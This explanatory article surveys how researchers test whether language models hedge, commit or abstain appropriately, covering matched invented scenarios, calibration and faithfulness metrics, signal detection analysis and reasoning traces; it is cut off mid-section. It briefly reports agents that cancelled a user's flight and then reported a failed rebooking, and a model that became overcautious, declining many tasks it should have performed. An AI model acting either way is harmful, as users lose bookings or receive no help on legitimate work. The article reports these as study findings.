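# Testing language-model hedging with controlled reasoning scenarios: how the tests are built and what they show about confidence

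## What hedging is and why researchers test it with invented scenarios

A hedge is wording, such as "probably" or "it may be", that weakens a speaker's commitment to an answer. People often hedge, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who relies on a model's answers has reason to care whether it hedges at the right moments. Researchers test this with small invented problems because they write all the evidence themselves and so know how firmly a model should answer.

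Suppose a toy is in a red, green or blue box. If a model is told that the toy is in neither the red box nor the green one, it should conclude that the toy "must be in the blue box". If it is told only that the toy isn't in the red box, "must" is wrong and "may" is right, because the toy could still be in the green box. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, built an experiment on stories like this one, using a task from child language research that dates from the early 1980s.

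A model commits when it gives an answer without weakening it, as in "the blue box" or "it must be in the blue box." It hedges when it weakens the answer, as in "it may be in the blue box." It abstains when it gives no answer, for example by replying that nobody could tell from this information or by asking whether anyone has looked in the green box. The evidence state is the information the model sees in one version of a problem. A scenario is determinate when the evidence excludes two of the three boxes, leaving one possible answer, and underdetermined when it excludes only one, leaving two. These two versions form a matched pair, differing only in the evidence under test.

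*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the standard semantics, in which logicians model "must" and "might" as quantifiers over possible worlds, or ways things could be. The story about the toy begins with three worlds, one per box. Excluding the red box leaves two. The toy is in the blue box in one of them, so "may" is correct, but "must" would require it to be there in both. Excluding the green box as well leaves only the world where the toy is in the blue box, so "must" becomes correct. "May" is still strictly true but weaker than the evidence allows, so a model that hedges there is overcautious rather than mistaken.

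Some researchers dispute that "must" expresses full commitment. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) argues that speakers use it when they lack outright knowledge. For example, someone watching the rain says "it is raining", not "it must be raining". The scale of commitment that Li and colleagues adopt also puts "must" a step below certainty. The difference hardly matters when only one box is left, so "must" can count as committing there, but it might matter a lot in a less constrained story.

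### Three things "uncertain" can mean

Suppose a model reads the underdetermined version and answers "it may be in the blue box". Calling the model uncertain could mean that the evidence doesn't determine the answer, that the model has low confidence in its answer, or that its wording expresses uncertainty. Only the first is a fact about the scenario, and it holds for any reader.

A model's wording can easily express uncertainty when the model is confident in its choice of words, and the reverse can also happen. A competent reasoner who knows that the toy could be in either of two boxes can be completely sure that "may" is the right word. If a model puts 99% of its probability on "may", it is confidently hedging. Another model might split its probability between "may" and "must" and then write "the blue box" without a hedge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) gives a similar case from ordinary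 question answering, in which a model has learned the answer but its responses vary because the question is ambiguous.

People hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) recounts from the linguistics literature that people hedge to be polite, and hedge more when they talk to a boss or a teacher. Models may have learned this wording without learning when people use it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counted markers of "performed hesitancy", wording that sounds unsure without any grounding, and found a density of 0.114 in model-written text against 0.057 and 0.058 in two groups of human texts. The exact ratio depends on how one separates performed from genuine doubt, which is hard to do.

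The technical vocabulary doesn't help much here. Machine-learning researchers separate "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, from "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the aleatoric kind with a fair coin, since no extra information can raise a prediction of heads above 50%. Linguists use "epistemic uncertainty" when there is too little information to tell whether a statement is true, and *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) uses the term this way. The uncertainty about the toy fits neither machine-learning category neatly. Opening the green box would resolve it, unlike the uncertainty about the coin, but more training wouldn't help a model that has only the story to go on.

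### How researchers read a model's confidence

To find out whether a model is unsure, as opposed to sounding unsure, researchers need some reading of its confidence. They use three.

Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in a model's output, either in words or as a number. Researchers typically prompt the model for a best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Numbers are easier to work with than words because a single word can cover a wide range of probabilities. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

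At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers with access to these token probabilities can look up the one for "may" or "blue". In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) score answers several tokens long by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that a long answer doesn't score low merely for being long.

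Sampling consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when it is asked the same question repeatedly with random sampling. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, computes it as the share of samples that match the most common answer. If 41 of 50 answers are "blue", consistency is 0.82.

Some methods combine stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over the ten digits with which a model could begin its stated confidence, weighting each by its probability.

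Kim and Kang's results count against treating token probability as a direct view of what the model "really" believes and stated confidence as a noisy report of it. Across five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated.

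Consistency has a different weakness, which is that a model can repeat the same mistake across samples. Ding tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, at least four fifths of the model's samples agreed, and the answer they agreed on was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but a smaller exploratory check on three newer Claude models suggested the same problem.

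Researchers then compare the model's measured confidence with how often it is right. Calibration is how closely the two match. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers commonly use three measures of calibration.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width as in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.
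- The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.
- AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5.

Two hypothetical models answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Model A gives 90% confidence on five questions and gets four of them right, then gives 60% on the other five and gets two right. Model B gives 60% on all ten.

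| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Model A's ECE is 0.15, the average of the 0.10 gap in its upper bin and the 0.20 gap in its lower bin. Model B has a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. So a low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence responds to anything. To test that, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the confidence changes.

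### What factual questions could and couldn't show

Early work on language-model hedging used trivia and exam questions and didn't vary the evidence. It concentrated on epistemic markers, the words and phrases that indicate how sure speakers are or how they know something.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested fifty such markers by adding them to prompts. For example, they followed "What is the capital of France?" with "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" and let the model finish the sentence. The GPT-3 model they mainly studied was 47% accurate after hedged openings and 40% accurate after confident ones. Training data may explain the difference. On Stack Exchange, a collection of question-and-answer websites that is common in training data, phrases like "I'm sure" and "it must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers,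 while "it could be" and "maybe it's" were about twice as frequent in answers as in questions. The models may have been copying the tentative way that people who know the answer tend to write.

A year later, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied the markers of certainty or doubt that models produce themselves. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine models from 2023 on exam questions from 57 subjects. When the prompt didn't ask for markers, only 5% of answers contained any. When it did, expressions of certainty outnumbered hedges, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so the hedges carried some information about whether an answer was correct.

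In the same study, participants relied on a plain "the answer is (A)" about as often as on "I'm certain", nearly 90% of the time in both cases, so a model that never hedges comes across as always sure. The study also tested a reward model, a program that predicts which responses human raters will prefer and is used to train language models. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Training a language model on scores like these would discourage hedging regardless of the evidence.

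It is hard to tell whether a model's hedging follows the evidence it was trained on, because researchers usually can't see that evidence. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Mauritania and answers, "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". The answer is correct, but whether the hedge was appropriate depends on what the model absorbed in training, which could be thousands of clear statements or a handful of contradictory ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well models recall scholarly references, had no access to the training data of any model it tested, so it used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in.

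Even a good stand-in would not separate the possible causes of a model's confidence. In *ComparisonQA* (2024), all the models became less accurate and less confident as the questions moved from common to rare knowledge. This would happen if confidence followed evidence, but rare topics are also harder and full of unfamiliar names, and people may write about them more tentatively. Ulmer and colleagues found that the markers most frequent in public text collections also tend to be the most frequent in model responses, though they could not confirm that the models had trained on those collections. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) asks whether a model's stated confidence rests on training examples about the topic or on examples that merely contain confident phrasing.

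Researchers have tried to reduce the problem while still using factual questions. Zhou and colleagues restricted their 2023 trivia to questions with frequent, one-word answers, which makes the difficulty somewhat more even. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) treats ambiguity in its question sets as negligible, while granting that some probably remains. Neither step shows what evidence a model has. Li and colleagues add that the questions may be in the training data, and that such question sets measure knowledge of the world without controlling the type of evidence or how strong a commitment that evidence calls for.

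### What an invented scenario fixes

The alternative is to supply the evidence. Reading-comprehension tests already did this by giving a model a passage and checking whether it abstained when the passage didn't contain the answer. Those tests used plain factual statements until *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) extended them to passages containing "may", "might" and conditionals. The three-box story goes further by letting its writer decide exactly how many possibilities the evidence leaves open.

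The toy's location isn't recorded anywhere outside the story, so the model has to rely on the story. The author also knows the warranted confidence, meaning the confidence that the evidence supports, if the story gives enough information. With two boxes excluded, it is 100%. With one excluded, it is 50% only if the toy was equally likely to be in each box, which the story doesn't specify. The story can still show that "must" is wrong when only one box is excluded, but a test of numerical confidence would have to state the odds.

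Both versions in a matched pair have the same topic, characters and vocabulary, so none of these can explain a difference in hedging between them. Pairs also reveal when a model answers out of fixed habit, because a model that always answers "may" gets half of the individual versions right but never both versions in a pair.

Even with these controls, a model's answers can have other explanations. The determinate version of the toy story contains an extra "not", and a model could in principle respond to that word instead of working out what follows from it. A model can also draw on stored knowledge, as the title of the reading-comprehension paper warns, and inventing the story reduces this but may not eliminate it. Finally, a model might understand that two boxes remain but have a poor sense of when English speakers use "may".

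Hedging also depends on the response threshold, the level of confidence below which a model hedges or abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated the threshold for abstaining at about 39% in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, when the instructions set no threshold. A model with the same confidence but a threshold of 60% would abstain far more often on the same problems. A researcher who writes a scenario controls the evidence in it but not the model's threshold.

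## How an answer is scored as hedging, committing or abstaining

Researchers have to sort a model's answers into hedges, commitments and abstentions before they can compare them with the evidence. An answer like "it must be in the blue box" is easy to classify, but most answers are harder when models can phrase them freely. Researchers use four methods, all of which can misclassify ordinary sentences.

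### Four ways to read the wording

A forced choice gives the model a few fixed phrases, such as "the toy must be in the blue box" and "the toy may be in the blue box". The researcher records which phrase the model picks, or which has the higher token probability, and doesn't have to interpret the answer. But a model that would have written "nobody could tell from this" in a free response has to pick "may", so the researcher records an abstention as a hedge. A forced choice also can't show whether the model would hedge if it weren't offered a hedged phrase.

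The alternative is to let the model write freely and search its answer for words from a list, such as "may", "probably" and "I think". This is easy to do and to repeat, but it can both overcount and miss hedges. "The toy is in the blue box, which may be the one by the window" counts as a hedge, although the only doubt is about where the box stands. "The green box can't be ruled out" contains no word from a typical list, so it counts as a commitment. Models also differ in the words they use to express doubt, so *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) built a separate list for each model it tested.

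A second language model can judge the whole answer. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) had a judge pick out each assertion in an answer and score its decisiveness, which they define as the probability a reader would assign to the assertion being true based only on the answer's wording. This handles the example of the box by the window, because the judge scores the side remark separately.

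Judges of this kind agree fairly well with people. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) labelled 100 answers by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.92 with GPT-5's scores (1 would mean both ranked the answers in the same order). A polite "I think" can still mislead a judge. If a model opens every answer with it, a judge will mark them all as somewhat doubtful. That matches how the answers sound, but the phrase doesn't show which ones the model is less confident in.

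Wording is an even less reliable sign of abstention when the model can act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. The final message reads like an abstention, but the user no longer has a flight. For tasks that change something, *AgentAbstain* therefore uses both the log of the agent's actions and a judge's reading of its message.

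The remaining method maps phrases to numbers. Eikema and colleagues took their mapping from a review of how people interpret such phrases: "possible" covers confidence from 40% to 55%, "likely" from 55% to 70%, and "very likely" from 80% to 90%. A table like this lets researchers compare hedges with numerical confidence, but the words may not be as precise as the numbers. For example, "The blue box can't be ruled out" is true whether the chance is 5% or 50%. Researchers who use a fixed table also assume that a phrase means the same thing in every task.

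Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small model to map whole sentences to confidence scores. Paid workers rated 10,000 model-written sentences for confidence from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. On the test sentences, the trained model had a mean squared error of 51, equivalent to an error of about 7 points. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 278 (about 17 points) with the decisiveness prompt from Yona and colleagues, and 183 (about 14 points) with a simpler prompt.

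Those figures probably overstate how well the mapper performs. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings that fell more than one standard deviation from the average for their level of confidence, and tested only on the 1,622 sentences that kept at least three ratings. This removed most of the sentences that people read in very different ways. The mapper, unlike GPT-5, had also been trained on ratings from the same pool of workers.

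Abstentions are hard to place on a numerical scale. Yona and colleagues excluded them, which removed 1% of answers under an ordinary prompt and 10% when the prompt asked the model to hedge if uncertain. Tao and colleagues excluded them when computing calibration error but counted them as zero confidence when computing AUROC. Either choice is reasonable for trivia, where every question has an answer the model could know. But in an underdetermined scenario, abstaining can be the right response, so excluding abstentions removes some of the model's correct responses. Counting them as zero confidence treats "nobody could tell where the toy is" as if it meant "the toy isn't in the blue box". Researchers who use scenarios need to score abstention as a separate category and decide beforehand in which scenarios it earns credit.

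### Judges that favour plain answers

Hedges should affect a judge's score for decisiveness but not its grade for correctness, because "I think it's Paris" is as correct as "it's Paris". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reported that judge models were biased against answers with epistemic markers, while human judges who graded a sample of 100 answers were not.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, looked at this more closely and partly disagreed. Their test set, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions. Each has a right and a wrong answer, and both are written in plain and hedged wording in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). In an 80-item pilot, the judge accepted 95% of the plain correct answers but only 60% of the hedged ones. At least part of the gap came from awkward Hindi sentences that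 the judge could plausibly have misread. After Datta and Baitalik rewrote the templates and enlarged the set, the judge accepted 99.8% of the plain correct answers and 99.9% of the hedged ones.

The bias came back when the judge compared two answers side by side, but it almost never outweighed correctness. When both answers were correct and differed only in wording, the judge chose the plain one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four a tie, though it could have called a tie every time. When the hedged answer was right and the plain one wrong, it chose the hedged answer in 1,277 of 1,280 cases.

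Datta and Baitalik tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and they point out that short factual questions favour answers phrased like the reference answer. Still, the preference resembles the one Zhou and colleagues found in a reward model. This suggests that a judge should grade each answer to a scenario separately, against a key showing whether the evidence supports "must", "may" or no answer. Without such a key, a judge asked to rank two answers might well prefer "it's in the blue box" to "it may be in the blue box" when the evidence supports only the hedged answer.

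### Comparing a hedge with the model's consistency

Knowing that an answer contains a hedge doesn't tell us whether the hedge matches anything about the model. Yona and colleagues proposed comparing how decisive each assertion sounds with how consistently the model repeats it. They call the result faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

Here n is the number of assertions in the answer, and Aᵢ is one of them. dec(Aᵢ) is the judge's decisiveness score, between 0 and 1. conf(Aᵢ) is a form of sampling consistency. Yona and colleagues ask the model the same question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that don't contradict the assertion. An answer scores 1 if decisiveness equals consistency for every assertion, and it loses points for hedging too much or too little.

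Suppose a model reads the story that excludes only the red box and answers, "The toy isn't in the red box. It's in the blue box." Both assertions have a decisiveness of 1. In 20 further answers, the model never puts the toy in the red box but puts it in the green box 9 times, so consistency is 1 for the assertion about the red box and 0.55 for the one about the blue box. The gaps between decisiveness and consistency are 0 and 0.45. Faithfulness is 1 minus their average of 0.225, or 0.775. If the model had written "it's probably in the blue box" and the judge had scored the decisiveness of that assertion at 0.7, faithfulness would have been 0.925. The safe assertion about the red box raises the original answer's score, which would be 0.55 without it.

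Faithfulness can also penalise the right answer to a scenario. A model that writes "it may be in the blue box" all 20 times is consistent, since none of its answers puts the toy anywhere else. If "may" has a decisiveness of 0.5, the answer scores only 0.5, even though the evidence warrants that hedge. Yona and colleagues largely avoided this problem by leaving out ambiguous questions. Researchers who write underdetermined scenarios can't avoid it. They also need to compare the wording with the confidence the evidence warrants, because faithfulness only measures how well a model's wording matches its consistency across repeated answers.

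To compare models, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by consistency, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins. They call this conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. If faithfulness were simply averaged over all answers, that model would score its own average consistency, which might be 0.8 on easy questions. Binning controls for differences in how confident models are, which is why *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also uses cMFG.

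The Gemini and GPT models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised some scores, to 0.70 at best. Results for newer models look similar, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) still describes language models as poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully. Eikema and colleagues tested three open models, which scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty. Training the models on their own answers, with hedges worked into the sentences to match each answer's consistency, raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79.

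These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can score well even when its hedges carry no information. Both Yona and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score a model gets when its decisiveness is unrelated to its consistency. That holds for a model that never hedges. But if a model hedges every answer equally, at a decisiveness of 0.5, and its answers cover all ten bins, its average gap is 0.25 and its cMFG is 0.75, higher than nearly every untrained model in these studies. A score of 0.70 could therefore come from vague wording alone. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and consistency in two of their best-scoring cases. Researchers should report that correlation alongside cMFG.

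Tao and colleagues compared hedges with correctness, and their results varied greatly between question sets. The confidence expressed in GPT-5 mini's wording had an AUROC of 0.76 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 0.54 on the easier NQ-Open. Prompting the model to hedge when uncertain raised these to 0.81 and 0.60. Abstentions counted as zero confidence, so the better result on SimpleQA might come partly from answers in which the model simply said it didn't know.

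### Why a hedging rate isn't enough

The same problem affects the simplest statistic, the share of answers that contain a hedge. Suppose Model C and Model D both hedge on 80% of underdetermined scenarios, but on determinate scenarios Model C hedges 10% of the time and Model D 60%. The two models look equally good on the underdetermined scenarios alone, even though Model D hedges often on both kinds.

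Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates a general tendency to favor one response from the ability to tell two situations apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to when language models act. The theory assumes that on each trial an observer receives some amount of evidence for a signal and reports the signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

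For hedging, we can treat an underdetermined scenario as the signal. Each scenario prompts some amount of doubt, and the model hedges when the doubt exceeds its threshold. The amounts form two bell curves, one for determinate scenarios and one, centred higher, for underdetermined ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H (the share of underdetermined scenarios on which the model hedges) and the false-alarm rate FA (the same share for determinate scenarios):

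d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. For Model C, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. For Model D, z(0.6) is 0.25, so d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on underdetermined scenarios | 80% | 80% |
| Hedges on determinate scenarios | 10% | 60% |
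| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 0.59 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | −0.55 |

A positive c means the model is reluctant to hedge and a negative c means it hedges readily, so c serves as the response threshold. Changing only the threshold changes both hedging rates but not d′.

Liu and colleagues found a very similar case when they told agents more firmly to refuse or ask for clarification in doubtful situations. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, correctly abstained on 93% of the tasks that called for it, up from 79%, but acted on only 56% of the tasks where it should act, down from 76%. Its d′ barely moved, from 1.73 to 1.77, while its criterion, c, fell from 0.01 to −0.65. Someone who looked only at the tasks that called for abstaining would have concluded that the model had become better at recognising them. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, did improve under the same instructions, with its d′ rising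 from 1.49 to 1.90 as its criterion fell.

The formulas fail if a model always hedges or never does, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. The usual fix is the "log-linear" correction, which adds half a response to each count and one to each total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it in the same analysis of refusals of unsafe requests. With this correction, a model that hedges on all 50 underdetermined and all 50 determinate scenarios has a hedging rate of 50.5/51, or 0.99, on both, which gives a d′ of zero and a c of about −2.3.

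The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for cases where they aren't. Scenarios could easily violate the assumption, for example if determinate ones all produce almost no doubt while underdetermined ones produce widely varying amounts. A single pair of hedging rates can't show whether the widths differ. If the model also gives graded confidence, researchers can use AUROC, which needs no assumption about the curves. AUROC here is the probability that a random underdetermined scenario gets lower confidence than a random determinate one.

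### Scoring matched pairs together

Matched pairs allow a simpler check, in which the model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of agent tasks this way, changing one thing, such as a name in the request or a field in a database, so that the agent should act in one version and abstain in the other. Like the model that always answers "may", an agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero.

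Guessing doesn't help much either. A model that hedges with probability p whatever the story says gets both versions right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%.

The paired score also shows how often a model gets both versions of a scenario right, which can't be worked out from separate averages. Model D hedges on 80% of underdetermined scenarios and commits on 40% of determinate ones. If these came in matched pairs, it could get both versions right in 20% to 40% of pairs, depending on how often its successes fall in the same pair. For Model C the range is 70% to 80%. On hidden-object stories like the one about the toy, a researcher should also require the model to name the right box in the determinate version. Hedging rates, and so d′, count a flat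 "it's in the green box" as a success whenever the story calls for commitment, even if the toy must be in the blue one.

Paired scores also depend on the model's threshold for hedging. When Claude Opus 4.7 received the firmer instructions, its paired score fell from 59% to 51%, although it distinguished the two kinds of task about as well as before. A low paired score could mean that a model can't tell the versions apart, or that it can but hedges too readily or too rarely. Reporting d′ and c alongside the paired score shows which explanation applies.

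### Hedges in the reasoning trace

Many current models write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem, before they give a final answer. Hedges in the trace often introduce possibilities that the model then checks. For example, a model might write, "Maybe it's in the green box. Wait, the story excludes that one too, so it's in the blue box." Its final answer should then name the blue box without hedging. Counting hedges across the whole output would mark this model as hesitant for checking its work, so hedges in the trace need a separate count.

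Pandey and colleagues counted the hedging words in traces from seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the count for each trace by one plus the number of words that indicate checking, such as "verify", on the idea that checking may resolve a doubt. A quarter of the traces had no hedging words, and their final answers were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers.

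The ratio of hedging to checking in a trace separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the models' stated confidence. Combining the ratio with stated confidence gave 0.79. Part of the link between hedging and correctness could be that easy questions produce both short, smooth traces and right answers.

Pandey and colleagues also rechecked the 54 answers that were marked wrong even though their traces contained no hedges, and judged only 8 to be real errors. This raised the accuracy of answers with hedge-free traces from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they didn't recheck the answers marked right, some of which may have matched an incorrect answer key, so 96.1% is the safer figure.

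The method also depends on how much of the reasoning trace a researcher can see. Three of the seven models provided only summaries of their reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53% of these summaries had no hedging words, compared with under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That difference may reflect how each company writes its summaries as much as how often the models are uncertain.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* whether each hedge in a reasoning trace matches the model's confidence at that point. They applied the faithfulness formula to individual steps, with a judge scoring how decisive each step sounds. Resampling the whole trace would have produced different steps each time, so they kept the text up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent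 with the original step. They also estimated confidence from token probabilities and from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to compute its next word.

One experiment tested how training on reasoning affects hedging by comparing ordinary models with versions further trained on reasoning traces from the open model DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46. Its confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 when measured from hidden states and from 0.74 to 0.79 when measured from token probabilities. The training had made the model's writing more hesitant without making the model less confident. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was less clear. Its confidence measured from token probabilities fell from 0.91 to 0.82, though its decisiveness fell much further, from 0.96 to 0.58.

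This is consistent with the results of Pandey and colleagues, because training can make a model hedge more on every question while it still hedges most on the questions it gets wrong. In signal detection terms, the criterion moves and some sensitivity remains. Comparing how much two models hedge in their traces is therefore a poor way to tell which model is less sure.

How closely hedges in a reasoning trace follow the model's confidence also depends on how that confidence is measured. Across the steps that Gani and colleagues scored, the rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness was 0.45 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, 0.21 from hidden states and 0.16 from repeated sampling. Token probabilities may correlate best partly because they depend on the exact wording of a step, which the judge also scores.

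## Scenarios in which logic settles how firmly to answer

A researcher needs an answer key to mark a hedge right or wrong, and logic provides the simplest one. In the toy story, the right word is "must" if a claim holds for every box that the evidence leaves open, "may" if it holds for only some of them, and "can't" if it holds for none.

| Evidence in the story | Boxes left | "The toy is in the blue box" is | Warranted wording |
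|---|---|---|---|
| Not in red, not in green | Blue | Necessary | "must" |
| Not in red | Green, blue | Possible | "may" |
| Not in blue | Red, green | Excluded | "can't" |

The key depends on a complete list of possibilities. The stories that Li and colleagues wrote include the sentence "A toy is hidden in one of these boxes." Without it the toy could be in the kitchen, and "may" would be the strongest warranted word even after two boxes had been ruled out. (Deleting a needed premise like this one is itself a way to make a problem unanswerable.)

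### Hidden-object stories

Li and colleagues generated 150 stories from five templates: the hidden object, a whodunnit, a journey between cities, a grocery store's promotion and a set of fictional characters. Each story had a determinate and an underdetermined version, and the model had to choose between a word for possibility ("may" or "might") and one for necessity ("must" or "has to").

The model answered in three formats. In the first, it filled the gap in "The toy _ be in the blue box" with one of the two words. In the second, it gave the number of the word. In the third, it was given two complete sentences and gave the number of the better one. A model that has learned what the words mean should do about equally well in all three.

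Fifty of the stories were plain, and another fifty followed a worked example with different colours or objects. In the last fifty, which were counterfactual, the toy is in the red box because Tom moved it there yesterday, and the model must describe where it would be if he hadn't. The expected answer is "has to" if Tom took it from the green box and "may" if he took it from "one of the other two boxes". The "has to" here is less secure than in the plain stories, because somebody else could have moved the toy.

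The eight models were open-weight Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right.

| Model | Accuracy | Paired accuracy | Same answer to both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 2.4% | 98% |
| Llama3-8B | 55.1% | 11.8% | 87% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2% | 11.8% | 87% |
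| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 45.1% | 54% |
| Llama3-70B | 79.6% | 59.1% | 41% |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 35% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.1% | 82.2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 90.7% | 9% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. With only two options, a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets one right and one wrong. Such a pair counts as half correct in accuracy and as wrong in paired accuracy, so the share of these pairs is twice the difference between the two scores.

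Qwen2-7B gave the same answer to both versions in nearly every pair, so its choice hardly depended on the evidence. Its accuracy of 51.2% was close to what guessing would produce, but it got both versions right in only 2.4% of pairs, compared with about 25% for guessing. Qwen2.5-72B did respond to the evidence, though it still gave the same answer to both versions in about one pair in eleven.

Models in all four families did better on the determinate stories, so their typical mistake was to choose "has to" while two possibilities were still open. The order of the options could explain part of this. In the prompts that Li and colleagues print, "may" always comes first and "has to" second, so a model that tends to pick the second option would make the same mistake. The format and the type of story had only small effects, which varied between model families.

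Adults scored 97% to 100% on hidden-object stories in earlier research on children's language. Li and colleagues use these scores as their human comparison but didn't test people on their own stories.

The second experiment tested how models use "know", "believe" and "doubt" in thirty stories about people who move things while others are away. In one, Ella leaves a patio where a pear is in a bottle, and Hunter then moves the pear to an envelope. The model has to complete sentences such as "I _ the pear is in the envelope". The correct answer is "know" for facts in the story, "believe" for a well-supported prediction about where someone will look, and "doubt" for a statement that the story doesn't support.

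The models' accuracy ranged from 36.4% to 72.8%, compared with about 33% for guessing. They did much better on facts than on predictions. Paired accuracy ranged from 12.2% to 54.2%. No model got all eight statements right in more than 5.6% of the stories.

This answer key is easier to dispute than the one for "may" and "has to". Someone who has followed the story could reasonably claim to know that Ella will look in the bottle, and "I doubt the pear is in the box" is oddly weak when the pear is in the envelope. So the second experiment is weaker evidence that the models' answers are too firm or not firm enough.

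### Newer models and the word "probably"

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, short yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences containing "probably", "might" and "must". The 14,320 prompts came from fifteen templates covering ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones.

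If Savir is probably going to be at the party, it follows that he might be there, but not that he is certain to be. Inferring "probably both" from "probably A" and "probably B" is also invalid, though less obviously. If two guests are each 60% likely to come, independently of each other, the chance that both come is only 36%.

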